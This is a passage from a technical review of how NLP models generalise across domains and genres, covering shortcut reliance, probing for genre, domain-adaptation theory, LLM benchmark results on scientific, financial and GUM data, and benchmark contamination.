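Many researchers use out-of-domain accuracy as a sign that a model has avoided shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested whether this holds for question answering. They ranked five popular models trained only on SQuAD, along with others they trained themselves, on five out-of-domain datasets.

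They also ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's development questions into those it could solve and those it could not. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by how much the model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table compares each accuracy ranking with the average ranking for avoiding shortcuts.

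| Dataset used to rank the models | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 55% |

Accuracy on SQuAD predicted shortcut use much better than accuracy on SearchQA or Natural Questions. This comparison somewhat favours SQuAD because the researchers measured the shortcuts on SQuAD questions. The model rankings are also uncertain because they cover only a small group of models.

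RoBERTa-Large relied on the same shortcuts about five times as much when Štefánik and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA or SearchQA as when they trained it on SQuAD. TriviaQA was nevertheless the best dataset for ranking models by shortcut use, so a dataset can be useful for detecting reliance on shortcuts even if training on it increases that reliance.

### Is a clean line a good sign?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong positive correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy is a reason to distrust a robustness benchmark. Suppose that some models treat the word "not" as a sign of contradiction. If this cue is equally reliable in the new data, these models gain accuracy on both tests, and the correlation stays strong. If the cue is misleading in the new data, the models that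 gained most from it in-domain should lose most out-of-domain, which weakens or reverses the correlation. A benchmark that can detect reliance on such cues should therefore not show a strong positive correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues find that most widely used benchmarks do show one, and conclude that they are poor tests of whether a model has avoided unreliable cues.

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that natural shifts may be mild. If the cues that help in one genre usually help in the next, the straight line holds for ordinary text, and a user who moves a model between such genres can rely on it. MultiNLI seems to be an example. Yuan and colleagues left its mismatched half out of BOSS because the two halves were "too similar". BOSS was built from the most damaging datasets, and benchmarks built this way may also exaggerate how often the line fails in practice.

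"Mild" here must mean that the useful cues survive, because accuracy can still fall substantially. In the SQuAD replication, models lost 14 points on Reddit questions, but their scores still followed a line closely. The reply therefore supports using the line to rank models on similar kinds of text. It does not answer Salaudeen and colleagues' objection about whether models have learned to do without unreliable cues. The matched and mismatched halves of MultiNLI share the same writing habits, so the good agreement between their scores is little evidence on that question.

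### Choosing between two close models

Even a genuine line may be of little help when the candidates are similar. A correlation measures how large the scatter around the line is compared with the spread of the models along it. If b is the slope, s_x the standard deviation of the in-domain scores and s_e the standard deviation of the distances from the line, then

r = b·s_x / √(b²·s_x² + s_e²)

In GLUE-X, b is 1.2, s_x is 2.9 points and s_e is about 1.0 point, which gives the correlation of 0.96. If the models were more alike but lay just as close to the line, the correlation would be lower, at 0.77 with an s_x of 1 point and 0.51 with an s_x of half a point.

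In the published scores, ten of the 19 models fall between 80 and 84 on GLUE, and the correlation among these ten is 0.70. Without DistilBERT, the weakest of them, it drops to 0.49. A study that includes both very weak and very strong models will therefore report a high correlation almost regardless of how well the benchmark separates the models a user would consider.

When choosing between two models, the scatter around the line matters more than the correlation. If the distances from the line are independent and roughly normally distributed, a model that leads by half a point on GLUE has about a two-in-three chance of also being better on GLUE-X, and one that leads by three points is nearly certain to be better. Excluding one tie, 12 pairs of models differed by half a point or less on GLUE, and the higher-scoring model was also better on GLUE-X in seven of them. It was better in every pair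 more than three points apart. The tied models, T5-base and ELECTRA-base, both scored 85.92 on GLUE but differed by 2.3 points on GLUE-X.

A small lead may also be due to chance in one training run. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, fine-tuned BERT Base 1,000 times on MRPC, changing only the random seed. The top 15% of runs on the validation data beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 percentage points. BERT Large runs, by contrast, varied much more in quality, and a run that did well on one set tended to do well on the other.

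Differences between runs can be larger on data from a new source. Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, after removing the noise due to limited test set size. The standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Copies with nearly identical accuracy on the photographs therefore differed measurably on the sketches, and no in-domain test, however large, could have identified the copies that did better on sketches.

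## Whether the representations themselves are independent of genre

Nangia and colleagues inferred "reasonably domain-independent representations" from the RepEval accuracies. They also examined the sentence vectors directly and concluded that these were "not genre-agnostic". Both conclusions can be true because they involve different senses of independence.

### Genre information that a classifier ignores

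A representation is independent of genre in the weak sense if it works equally well for the task in every genre. Such a representation can still reveal which genre a text belongs to, which the strict sense rules out.

Suppose the task is to tell praise from criticism, and an encoder turns each sentence into two numbers.

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| Praise in a telephone call | (1, 3) |
| Criticism in a telephone call | (−1, 3) |
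| Praise in a travel guide | (1, −3) |
| Criticism in a travel guide | (−1, −3) |

A classifier that uses only the first number is always right in both genres, so the encoding is independent of genre in the weak sense. It is not independent in the strict sense, because a classifier can always identify the genre from the second number alone.

Genre can even dominate such an encoding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.8 between the vectors for praise and criticism in telephone calls, but −0.8 between those for praise in a call and praise in a guide.

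The genre information is harmless only if the classifier doesn't use it. A classifier trained only on telephone calls might learn to label a sentence as praise whenever the two numbers add up to more than 3. That rule makes no errors on telephone calls, but it labels every sentence in the travel guides as criticism.

### The nearest-neighbour check at RepEval

Nangia and colleagues drew 1,000 random sentences from the matched test set, which covers the five training genres. For each, they found the sentence in the whole set with the most similar vector, and counted how often the two sentences came from the same genre. The five genres have equal numbers of test pairs, so if the vectors held no information about genre, the genres would match about 20% of the time. The table shows these results alongside the accuracy of each team's single model, which Nangia and colleagues report separately.

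| System | Nearest neighbour in the same genre (%) | Matched accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Balazs and colleagues | 69.2 | 72.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| University of Malta | 67.0 | 70.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 54.7 | 67.9 |

In more accurate systems, more of a vector's neighbours tended to come from the same genre. The correlation is 0.92, or 0.72 without the weakest system, but it is based on only five systems. The organisers suggested that clustering by genre is associated with the overall quality of a system's vectors.

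The check has a serious flaw. Each premise in MultiNLI has three hypotheses, and a sentence's nearest neighbour is often its own premise or one of its own hypotheses, which has the same genre by construction. The organisers mention this, but they compared each sentence with the whole set, so these matches count towards the percentages.

Their two printed examples show how much this can matter. In one, all five systems matched a hypothesis from Slate, about critics who loved a Merchant-Ivory film, to its own premise. Without that premise, the nearest neighbour would still come from Slate for three systems, but it would come from a telephone call for Balazs and colleagues' system and from a travel guide for Yang and colleagues' system. The other example is a Travel sentence about students who love their school's history. Four of the five systems matched it to a sentence from another genre that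 also mentioned school and love.

Let q be the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour comes from their own group, meaning a premise and the hypotheses written for it. Let p be the share of the remaining sentences whose neighbour has the same genre. The published percentage is then

q + (1 − q) · p

If the vectors contained no information about genre, p would be 0.2. In that case, Nie and Bansal's system would still reach 74% if about two thirds of its neighbours came from the sentence's own group (q = 0.675), and Yang and colleagues' system would reach 54.7% with a q of 0.43. But if q were 0.5 for Nie and Bansal's system, p would be 0.48, which would be clear evidence that the vectors cluster by genre. The organisers did not publish q, so the percentages can't show whether the vectors cluster this way.

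The flaw could also explain why better systems scored higher. A good encoder should place a premise near the sentences written about it, and the organisers noticed that in the better systems, some sentences had all three of their nearest neighbours in their own group. A higher percentage may therefore result from a larger q, without any increase in clustering by genre.

Removing a sentence's whole group before looking for its nearest neighbour would fix this. It would also help to remove other sentences from the same article or telephone call, since they share a topic. Running the same check on simple sums of word vectors would give a comparison. The original check covered only seen genres, although the claim of domain independence rested on accuracy in unseen ones. Repeating it on the mismatched half would show whether sentences from unseen genres cluster too.

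### Genre in pretrained models

Studies of pretrained models give better evidence that sentence vectors carry information about where a sentence came from. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 distinct sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. For each model, they averaged the final vectors of the words in each sentence, then grouped the sentences into five clusters without using the source labels. They measured purity, the share of sentences that come from the most common source in their cluster. With five equally common sources, purity can't be lower than 20%.

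| Model | Purity with five clusters (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT Base | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa Base | 79.1 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 |
| XLNet | 55.7 |
| word2vec, averaged word vectors | 53.7 |

BERT therefore separates these sources well without being trained to do so. Fine-tuned on MultiNLI, BERT Base scored only about one point lower on unseen genres than on seen ones. XLNet's clusters were much less pure, but its gap on MultiNLI was also small, at less than one point. We would expect this if a classifier can ignore the information about the source. The comparison is loose, though, because the sources differ from MultiNLI's genres and fine-tuning may remove some of the information.

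The clusters reflect topic and style as well as source. BERT placed "Viruses and virus-like organisms", a phrase from a legal text, among the medical sentences. Of the 597 sentences that wrongly joined the software cluster, more than half contained numbers. The subtitle cluster attracted sentences with questions and personal pronouns, which are common in conversation.

A more direct method is probing, or training a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from a model's internal vectors. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) probed Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, for five categories of machine-written text: instructions, explanations, speech, narrative and code. The best probe reached an F1 score of 98. On eight categories of real web pages, such as news reports, personal blogs and discussions, the best score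 was 71. Probes did worse on a copy of the model with random weights, so training made the categories easier to recover.

Some of the difference between 98 and 71 probably comes from the categories, since code is easy to tell from narrative and a news report can resemble an opinion piece. The machine-written passages came from only 669 prompts. Passages from one prompt share a subject, so with a random split a probe could rely on the subject, much as one can use a premise to find its own hypotheses.

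Genre can also be recovered across languages. *How Universal is Genre in Universal Dependencies?* (2021) describes a method for recovering it from multilingual BERT in a collection of 114 languages, even though sentences there usually resemble sentences in related languages more than sentences in the same genre.

A successful probe may also have found something other than genre. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines probes that seemed to identify which of three kinds of reasoning a question required. The questions came from three datasets with different formats, and the paper concludes that the probes detected the format. The same could happen in MultiNLI, whose telephone transcripts often have no capital letters or punctuation. According to Nangia and colleagues, an automatic parser treated 71% of Telephone premises as full sentences, compared with at least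 90% in every other genre. A probe could identify most Telephone premises from such features without detecting anything else about how people talk on the phone.

### Carrying information and using it

Even a sound probe shows only that a vector carries information, not that the model uses it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on messages that varied in the name at the end and in whether the wording was associated with women or men. Probes could recover both the gender of the name and the style of wording from the model's vectors, most accurately at the same layer, but only the wording affected the model's output.

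An experiment on MultiNLI suggests that genre, or the vocabulary that comes with it, can affect how a model processes a sentence. The model in *Dynamic Meta-Embeddings for Improved Sentence Representations* (2018) learned how much weight to give each of three sets of word vectors, computed from books, Wikipedia and film subtitles. It relied heavily on the book vectors for fiction and on the Wikipedia vectors for travel guides. Less intuitively, it made more use of the subtitle vectors for government documents and seemed to give more weight to the book vectors for telephone calls. The weights differed by genre even though the model received no genre labels, so the model was not strictly genre-independent.

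Testing the weak sense instead requires checking whether the information relevant to the task has the same form in every genre. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, ran such a test on four language models with two to eight billion parameters. They asked each model whether answers to medical questions were correct, and trained a linear probe on the model's internal vectors to predict whether each answer was actually correct.

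To change only the style, they had another language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. They trained the probe on 400 questions in textbook style and tested it on the other 100 in all four styles. They kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split, so the probe could not benefit from having seen the same facts in another style. The RepEval check lacked this kind of control.

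Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What changed | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probe kept much of its accuracy when the style changed, so the vectors seem to represent correctness similarly, but not identically, across styles. Accuracy fell most when the dataset changed. Question format did not explain this loss when Mishra and colleagues tested it by rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions. They may have slightly underestimated the loss from a change of style, because they used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style. For the new datasets, they kept the layer that had worked best on the original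 one.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Theory offers a reason to want vectors that hide the genre. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much a classifier's error can grow when it moves from a source domain S to a target domain T. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, h one of them, and ε its error rate. Apart from a term for the limited number of examples,

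ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error on the source domain, which an ordinary benchmark measures.

The second term is a divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. A difference between the domains therefore affects this term only if it changes how often some pair of classifiers in H disagree.

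The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two domains. If it is large, no classifier in H works well on both, and a low source error is little assurance of a low target error.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves this lowest total. On the target domain, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate can exceed their disagreement rate on the source domain by at most ½ d(S, T). The source disagreement rate is, in turn, at most the sum of their errors on the source domain. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

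For the encoder with two numbers, the divergence depends on which classifiers H contains. If H contains only classifiers that use the first number, and praise is equally common in both genres, the divergence is zero. If H also contains classifiers that use the second number, ½ d(S, T) rises to 1, its maximum, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. A particular classifier may still ignore the second number and be right in both genres.

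Genre probes are closely related to this divergence. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a similar quantity by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If its error rate is e on equal numbers of examples from each, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), so a probe with a 10% error rate gives 1.6. For most choices of H, d(S, T) is at least this large, so the bound allows the target error to be 80 percentage points higher than the source error. A successful genre probe therefore removes the guarantee of good performance on a new genre, but it does not predict poor performance.

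### When hiding the domain causes errors

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that an encoder can fail completely even if it makes the domains indistinguishable and keeps the source error low, an approach the bound seems to support. In the paper's example, each input is a single number x.

| Domain | Range of x | Label is 1 when | Encoding z |
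|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | x > −½ | x + 1 |
| Target | 1 to 2 | x < 1½ | x − 1 |

Before encoding, a classifier that answers 1 when x lies between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, is right on both domains. The encoder then shifts both domains onto the range from 0 to 1, where their distributions match exactly. But the label is now 1 above ½ in the source domain and below ½ in the target domain. For example, the source input −0.25, with label 1, and the target input 1.75, with label 0, both become 0.75, so any answer a classifier gives for 0.75 is wrong in one of the domains.

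The same holds for every value of z, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. A classifier with no errors on the source domain misclassifies every target example. The bound still holds, because the encoder reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1.

The same can happen in language. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, so if an encoder removes information about which product a review describes, no classifier using its output can interpret the phrase correctly for both.

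A second problem arises when the labels are not equally common in the two domains. Suppose half the source examples are positive and 90% of the target examples are. If the encoded domains have identical distributions, any classifier answers "positive" equally often in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit of this kind:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(vectors))²

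Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target distributions, of labels in the first term and of encoded vectors in the second. The inequality applies when the label distance is at least as large as the vector distance. Its minimum in this example is only about 7%, looser than the direct argument gives, but it also covers encoders that match the domains imperfectly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that aim for identical representations "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

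This second problem hardly applies to MultiNLI, where the three labels are about equally common in every genre. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out that the lower limit is uninformative when the label distributions are the same. The first problem could still occur in MultiNLI, because it occurs in the example with shifted numbers, where the labels are also equally common in both domains.

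Zhao and colleagues also trained networks both to recognise digits and to hide which of two image collections each digit came from. Accuracy on the target collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, even though accuracy on the source collection kept improving. The label distributions of the two collections differed, as the theory requires.

### Adversarial training in MRQA 2019

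One team in the MRQA question-answering competition tried to enforce this kind of independence. Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, trained BERT together with a second network, the discriminator, which tried to identify which of the six training datasets a question came from. BERT learned to answer questions and, at the same time, to make the discriminator's guesses as close as possible to equal probabilities for all six. Its training loss was

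L = L_QA + λ · L_adv

where L_QA penalises wrong answers and L_adv measures how far the discriminator's output is from equal probabilities. The weight λ, unrelated to the λ in the bound, was 0.01.

Fisch and colleagues report that the method raised average F1 on the twelve held-out datasets by 1.9 points with BERT Base and by 0.4 points with BERT Large. It helped on nine datasets and hurt on some of the others. Lee and colleagues report that with BERT Base, on development questions, F1 rose by 4.6 points on film plots and 3.6 on school textbooks but fell by 0.8 on biomedical abstracts.

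The BERT Large entry also beat the organisers' baseline by about half a point on the training datasets, so its gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets was no smaller than the baseline's. The improvement looks more like slightly better question answering in general than greater independence from the source.

It is also unclear how independent the representations became. The discriminator received only one summary vector for each question and passage, but a BERT system finds the answer using separate vectors for the words of the passage, and those could still reveal the dataset. The obvious check is to train a new classifier to recover the dataset from each kind of vector, but Lee and colleagues don't report doing this.

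A later system, *QAGAN* (2022), used a similar method and improved F1 on MRQA data by 5.6%. But its best version also changed how the model chose the end of an answer, and the paper credits that change with much of the improvement, so the result doesn't show how much hiding the dataset helped.

### Geometry as a predictor

If accuracy is an incomplete guide to a model's representations, measurements of the model's internal structure might predict performance on new text better than accuracy does. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters excluding word vectors, on different amounts of text and with different training settings.

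Their main measure was the effective rank of the matrix that turns a model's final vector into a score for each word in its vocabulary. It estimates how many directions the matrix really uses. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in each direction, and p_k is σ_k divided by their sum, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

A matrix with four equally strong directions has an effective rank of 4. If one direction dominates, the value is close to 1.

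Kulkarni and colleagues measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss on text like the training data (in-domain loss) predicted loss on a different kind of text well, and the relationship was nearly linear. Effective rank, a geometric measure, did not consistently predict loss on the different kind of text. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same in-domain loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Batch size and other training settings strongly affected effective rank, often without a matching change in performance. Two other geometric measures were no more reliable, and neither was the geometry of the models' final vectors.

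In these models, an ordinary in-domain score predicted performance on new data better than the geometric measures did. But the new data in the main comparison was computer code, which differs from the training text far more than a fundraising letter differs from a magazine article. The geometric measures also describe how widely vectors spread out, not whether any direction reveals the genre. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Python code, neither effective rank nor in-domain loss before fine-tuning reliably predicted how well the models performed.

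## Large language models with no fixed training genre

The RepEval organisers could list the five genres in their systems' training data, but nobody can do this for a recent large language model, because its developers train it on a large part of the web and seldom publish the details. Users then describe a task in a prompt, with a few solved examples or none. Fundraising letters, product reviews and interview transcripts are all on the web, so a model that does worse in one of these genres than in another may still have been trained on it.

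### What "in-domain" can mean

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that training corpora are now so large that it is difficult to define what a model has not seen. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training on a broad mixture can make many target domains "less exotic", because the model may have seen similar language elsewhere. A model's familiarity with a genre is therefore a matter of degree.

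A task can also be unfamiliar to a model even when the text is familiar. The model's training data may include thousands of company reports but no examples of someone judging whether a sentence follows from one. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution on which a language model is evaluated. By that definition, a model can be out of domain on ordinary text if the benchmark uses its labels in an unusual way.

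Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) tested FinMA 7B on *FinNLI*, an NLI dataset of financial text. FinMA is a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to follow instructions on financial tasks. Its macro F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) was 23.2, compared with 34.9 for an ordinary Llama 2 chat model of the same size and about 33 for random guessing. Extra training on financial tasks did not prepare FinMA for a new task on financial text.

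### Inference in scientific papers

*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) follows the design of the unseen-genre half of MultiNLI. In its task, the second of two sentences from a research paper may restate or specify the first, draw a conclusion from it, contrast with it, or be unrelated to it. The existing training data, including the SciNLI dataset, came only from computer science papers. The new test set has 800 sentence pairs each from psychology, engineering and public health.

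The researchers collected most of the pairs by searching for sentences that begin with a phrase such as "However" or "Therefore". They deleted the phrase and used it to label the pair. Three annotators with knowledge of the field then labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which most annotators agreed with the original label.

The table gives macro F1 scores from 2025. The spread is the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst fields, calculated before rounding. The examples in the prompts come from SciNLI, whose papers are all about computational linguistics.

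| Model | Psychology | Engineering | Public health | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 52.4 | 50.1 | 47.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 63.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | 54.3 | 58.5 | 51.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, four examples | 63.5 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 1.6 |
| Phi-3, no examples | 55.4 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 6.1 |
| Phi-3, four examples | 58.0 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 4.5 |
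| SciBERT, fine-tuned on computer science | 79.2 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 2.7 |

Including four examples in the prompt raised the overall scores of all six prompted models in the study by 3 to 17 points and narrowed each model's spread in scores between fields. The examples contained nothing about psychology, engineering or public health, so they presumably helped by showing how the benchmark uses its labels. With 800 pairs per field, chance would produce a spread of about three points between three equally difficult fields, so GPT-4o and Gemini show no detectable difference between fields when given examples.

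SciBERT, a small model pretrained on scientific papers, beat the best prompted model by 15 points overall. Some of this lead probably comes from artifacts in the benchmark that SciBERT learned during fine-tuning. When Shaik and colleagues gave SciBERT only the second sentence of each pair, it still scored 56.5. Guessing among four equally common labels would give 25, and GPT-4o scored 50.3 with both sentences and no examples. Shaik and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the dataset has no such artifacts, because 56.5 is far below the 78.2 that SciBERT reached with both sentences.

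Phi-3's results give a rough estimate of transfer loss, the drop in score when the examples in the prompt come from a different field than the test pairs. With SciNLI examples in the prompt, it scored 59.67 on SciNLI and 55.84 on the three new fields, a gap of 3.8 points. With examples from the new fields, it scored 56.96 on them. The transfer loss is therefore only 1.1 points, and the other 2.7 reflect the difficulty of the new pairs. Even the 1.1 points may be noise, since scores varied by about a point depending on which examples the prompt contained.

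The study reports how well its annotators agreed, but not human accuracy scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.78 in psychology, 0.70 in engineering and 0.65 in public health. Without examples, GPT-4o and Phi-3 also scored highest in psychology and lowest in public health, so part of the difference in their scores between fields may come from pairs that people also find unclear.

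### Inference in financial text

Research papers in different fields have much the same style. *FinNLI* covers a wider range of styles, with premises from annual reports, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the hypotheses, and three finance professionals labelled each of the 3,304 test pairs.

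Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of the prompted models, at 78.6. Magomere and colleagues do not break this score down by genre, but they report how the source and style of the hypotheses affected it. The table compares Llama 3.1 70B with BART, an older pretrained model fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

| Hypotheses | BART trained on MultiNLI | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Llama | 80.4 | 78.8 |
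| Written by GPT-4 | 65.2 | 77.3 |

BART's scores differed by 15 points depending on which of two models wrote the hypotheses, but by only six points between its best and worst genre. It scored 78.3 on hypotheses in the style of a financial textbook and 60.7 on those in the style of social media. Llama's score did not differ significantly between styles. Some of the 15-point difference may come from the instructions for writing hypotheses, which the researchers also changed between rounds of annotation. Still, researchers who used a different writer for each genre could easily mistake the writer's effect for an effect of genre.

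Ambiguity can also look like a genre effect. Llama scored 82.5 on pairs that all three annotators labelled the same way with high confidence, and 67.2 on the rest. Premises from earnings calls often contain words such as "it" or "here" that refer to something outside the excerpt. A low score on such a genre would partly reflect this missing context.

### Speech and writing in GUM

GUM, the Georgetown corpus with 16 genres, has more variety and a single annotation scheme. *GUMBridge* (Levine and Zeldes, 2025) used it to test large language models on bridging, where a phrase makes sense only in relation to something mentioned earlier. In "There is a house. The door is red", the reader must infer that the door belongs to the house. The models first had to find such phrases, then identify what each one depends on (its antecedent).

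| | Finding the phrase (F1) | Identifying the antecedent (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen3 235B | 17 | 17 |
| Human pairs, average | 62 | 84 |
| Human pairs, range | 24–83 | 45–94 |

The human figures measure agreement between two annotators on a different part of the corpus. They also include antecedents only for phrases that both annotators found, which makes the human task easier than the models'. People disagree a lot about bridging, so GPT-5's low scores don't all reflect misunderstanding.

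GPT-5 did worse in the spoken genres than in the written ones on every measure. Levine and Zeldes don't give separate human results for speech and writing, so it isn't clear whether speech is harder for people too. The prompts could also have contributed. Those for finding an antecedent included only the sentence and the 150 tokens before it. If antecedents fall outside that range more often in conversation than in writing, the limit would lower GPT-5's scores on speech.

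GPT-4o had similar difficulty with conversation in a different task. In *GUM-SAGE*, Lin and Zeldes (2025) asked it to decide whether each person or thing in a document also appeared in a summary of it. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 75, against 77 for a much smaller system built to track references, whose advantage was clearest in conversations and vlogs. But the smaller system had trained on GUM data, which exposed it to both the genres and the corpus's rules for marking phrases, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

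The most recent evaluation, *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, October 2026), studied discourse parsing. A discourse parser segments a text into units, as in DISRPT 2025, and then joins them in a tree that shows how they relate. The table gives results on GUM's test set. The last column counts the parts of the tree that a system got completely right.

| System | Segmentation (F1) | Complete tree (F1) |
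|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder, 400 million parameters, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion, fine-tuned | 95.9 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion, five examples | 60.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion, five examples | 84.7 | 15.3 |

When given the correct units, almost every system attached them to one another more accurately in writing than in speech. DeepSeek was the exception, but its result is weak evidence of how well it understands speech. It produced a valid tree for only 17 of the 32 documents in that test, and the comparison leaves out the other 15. If it failed mainly on the harder conversations, its speech score would be inflated.

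Its low overall score also partly reflects these failures, because an invalid tree counts as completely wrong. Gessler and Zeldes forced Qwen 3.5 to follow the output format. Without that constraint, the larger Qwen model failed on 30 of the 32 GUM documents but only 13 of 38 newspaper articles. Someone carelessly comparing the two corpora could mistake these formatting failures for a loss of understanding across genres.

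The test set has only two documents per genre, which is too few to compare individual genres. None of these three GUM studies reports how the models did on the eight unusual genres in GENTLE. Most of the models tested are also much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the scores are more useful for understanding measurement problems than for judging what current models can do.

### Fine-tuning on one genre

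Fine-tuning gives a large model a definite training source. Shaik and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on SciNLI, which covers only computational linguistics. The fine-tuned model scored 83.8 on SciNLI and 82.9 on the three new fields, a gap of 0.9 points with a margin of error of about 1.9. When Llama 2 was given four SciNLI examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, it scored only 46.2 on the new fields. Training on one field therefore improved its score on others by almost 37 points.

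Shaik and colleagues don't give the fine-tuned model's score for each new field, so this result doesn't show whether the spread of its scores across fields narrowed. *FinNLI* reports scores before and after fine-tuning, but for BART, which has only 406 million parameters and was fine-tuned on data from all three genres.

| BART | Annual reports | SEC filings | Earnings calls | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
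| Trained on MultiNLI | 70.0 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 6.0 |
| Then fine-tuned on *FinNLI* | 73.9 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 0.4 |

Before fine-tuning, BART scored highest on earnings calls, which Magomere and colleagues attribute to the telephone transcripts and speeches in MultiNLI. Fine-tuning removed the difference by raising the scores on reports and filings by about four points and lowering the score on calls by 1.6. The lower score on calls may come from errors in the training labels, which Llama generated and nobody checked. In the test data, experts changed about a quarter of the labels that Llama had generated with the same instructions.

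Larger fine-tuned models can also perform about equally well on speech and writing. After Gessler and Zeldes fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 on GUM, the model segmented speech with an F1 of 95.4 and writing with an F1 of 96.2. But GUM's training data includes both, so this result doesn't show how well the model would segment speech after training on writing alone.

These results seem to conflict with earlier ones, where fine-tuning made language models less robust on other question-answering and NLI datasets. The difference may be that those tests changed how examples were written or labelled, whereas SciNLI and the new scientific test set used the same procedure. If so, fine-tuning makes a model depend more on a benchmark's conventions than on its source text. To test this properly, researchers would have to fine-tune a current large model on one genre and compare its scores on several very different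 genres before and after.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its test data was in a model's training data. Sometimes the training data includes only the text and not the labels, which *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) calls text contamination. This is very likely for SQuAD and MultiNLI, because most of their source text is freely available online. If a model was trained on the text of MultiNLI's fundraising letters, letters are no longer an unseen genre for it, even if the labels weren't in its training data.

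Madaan and colleagues looked for contamination of MultiNLI in two models that they trained from scratch on two trillion tokens, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Because they had the training data, they could calculate what share of each test pair consisted of eight-token strings that also occurred in it. They marked pairs above a chosen threshold as contaminated and computed

estimated gain = accuracy on all pairs − accuracy on uncontaminated pairs

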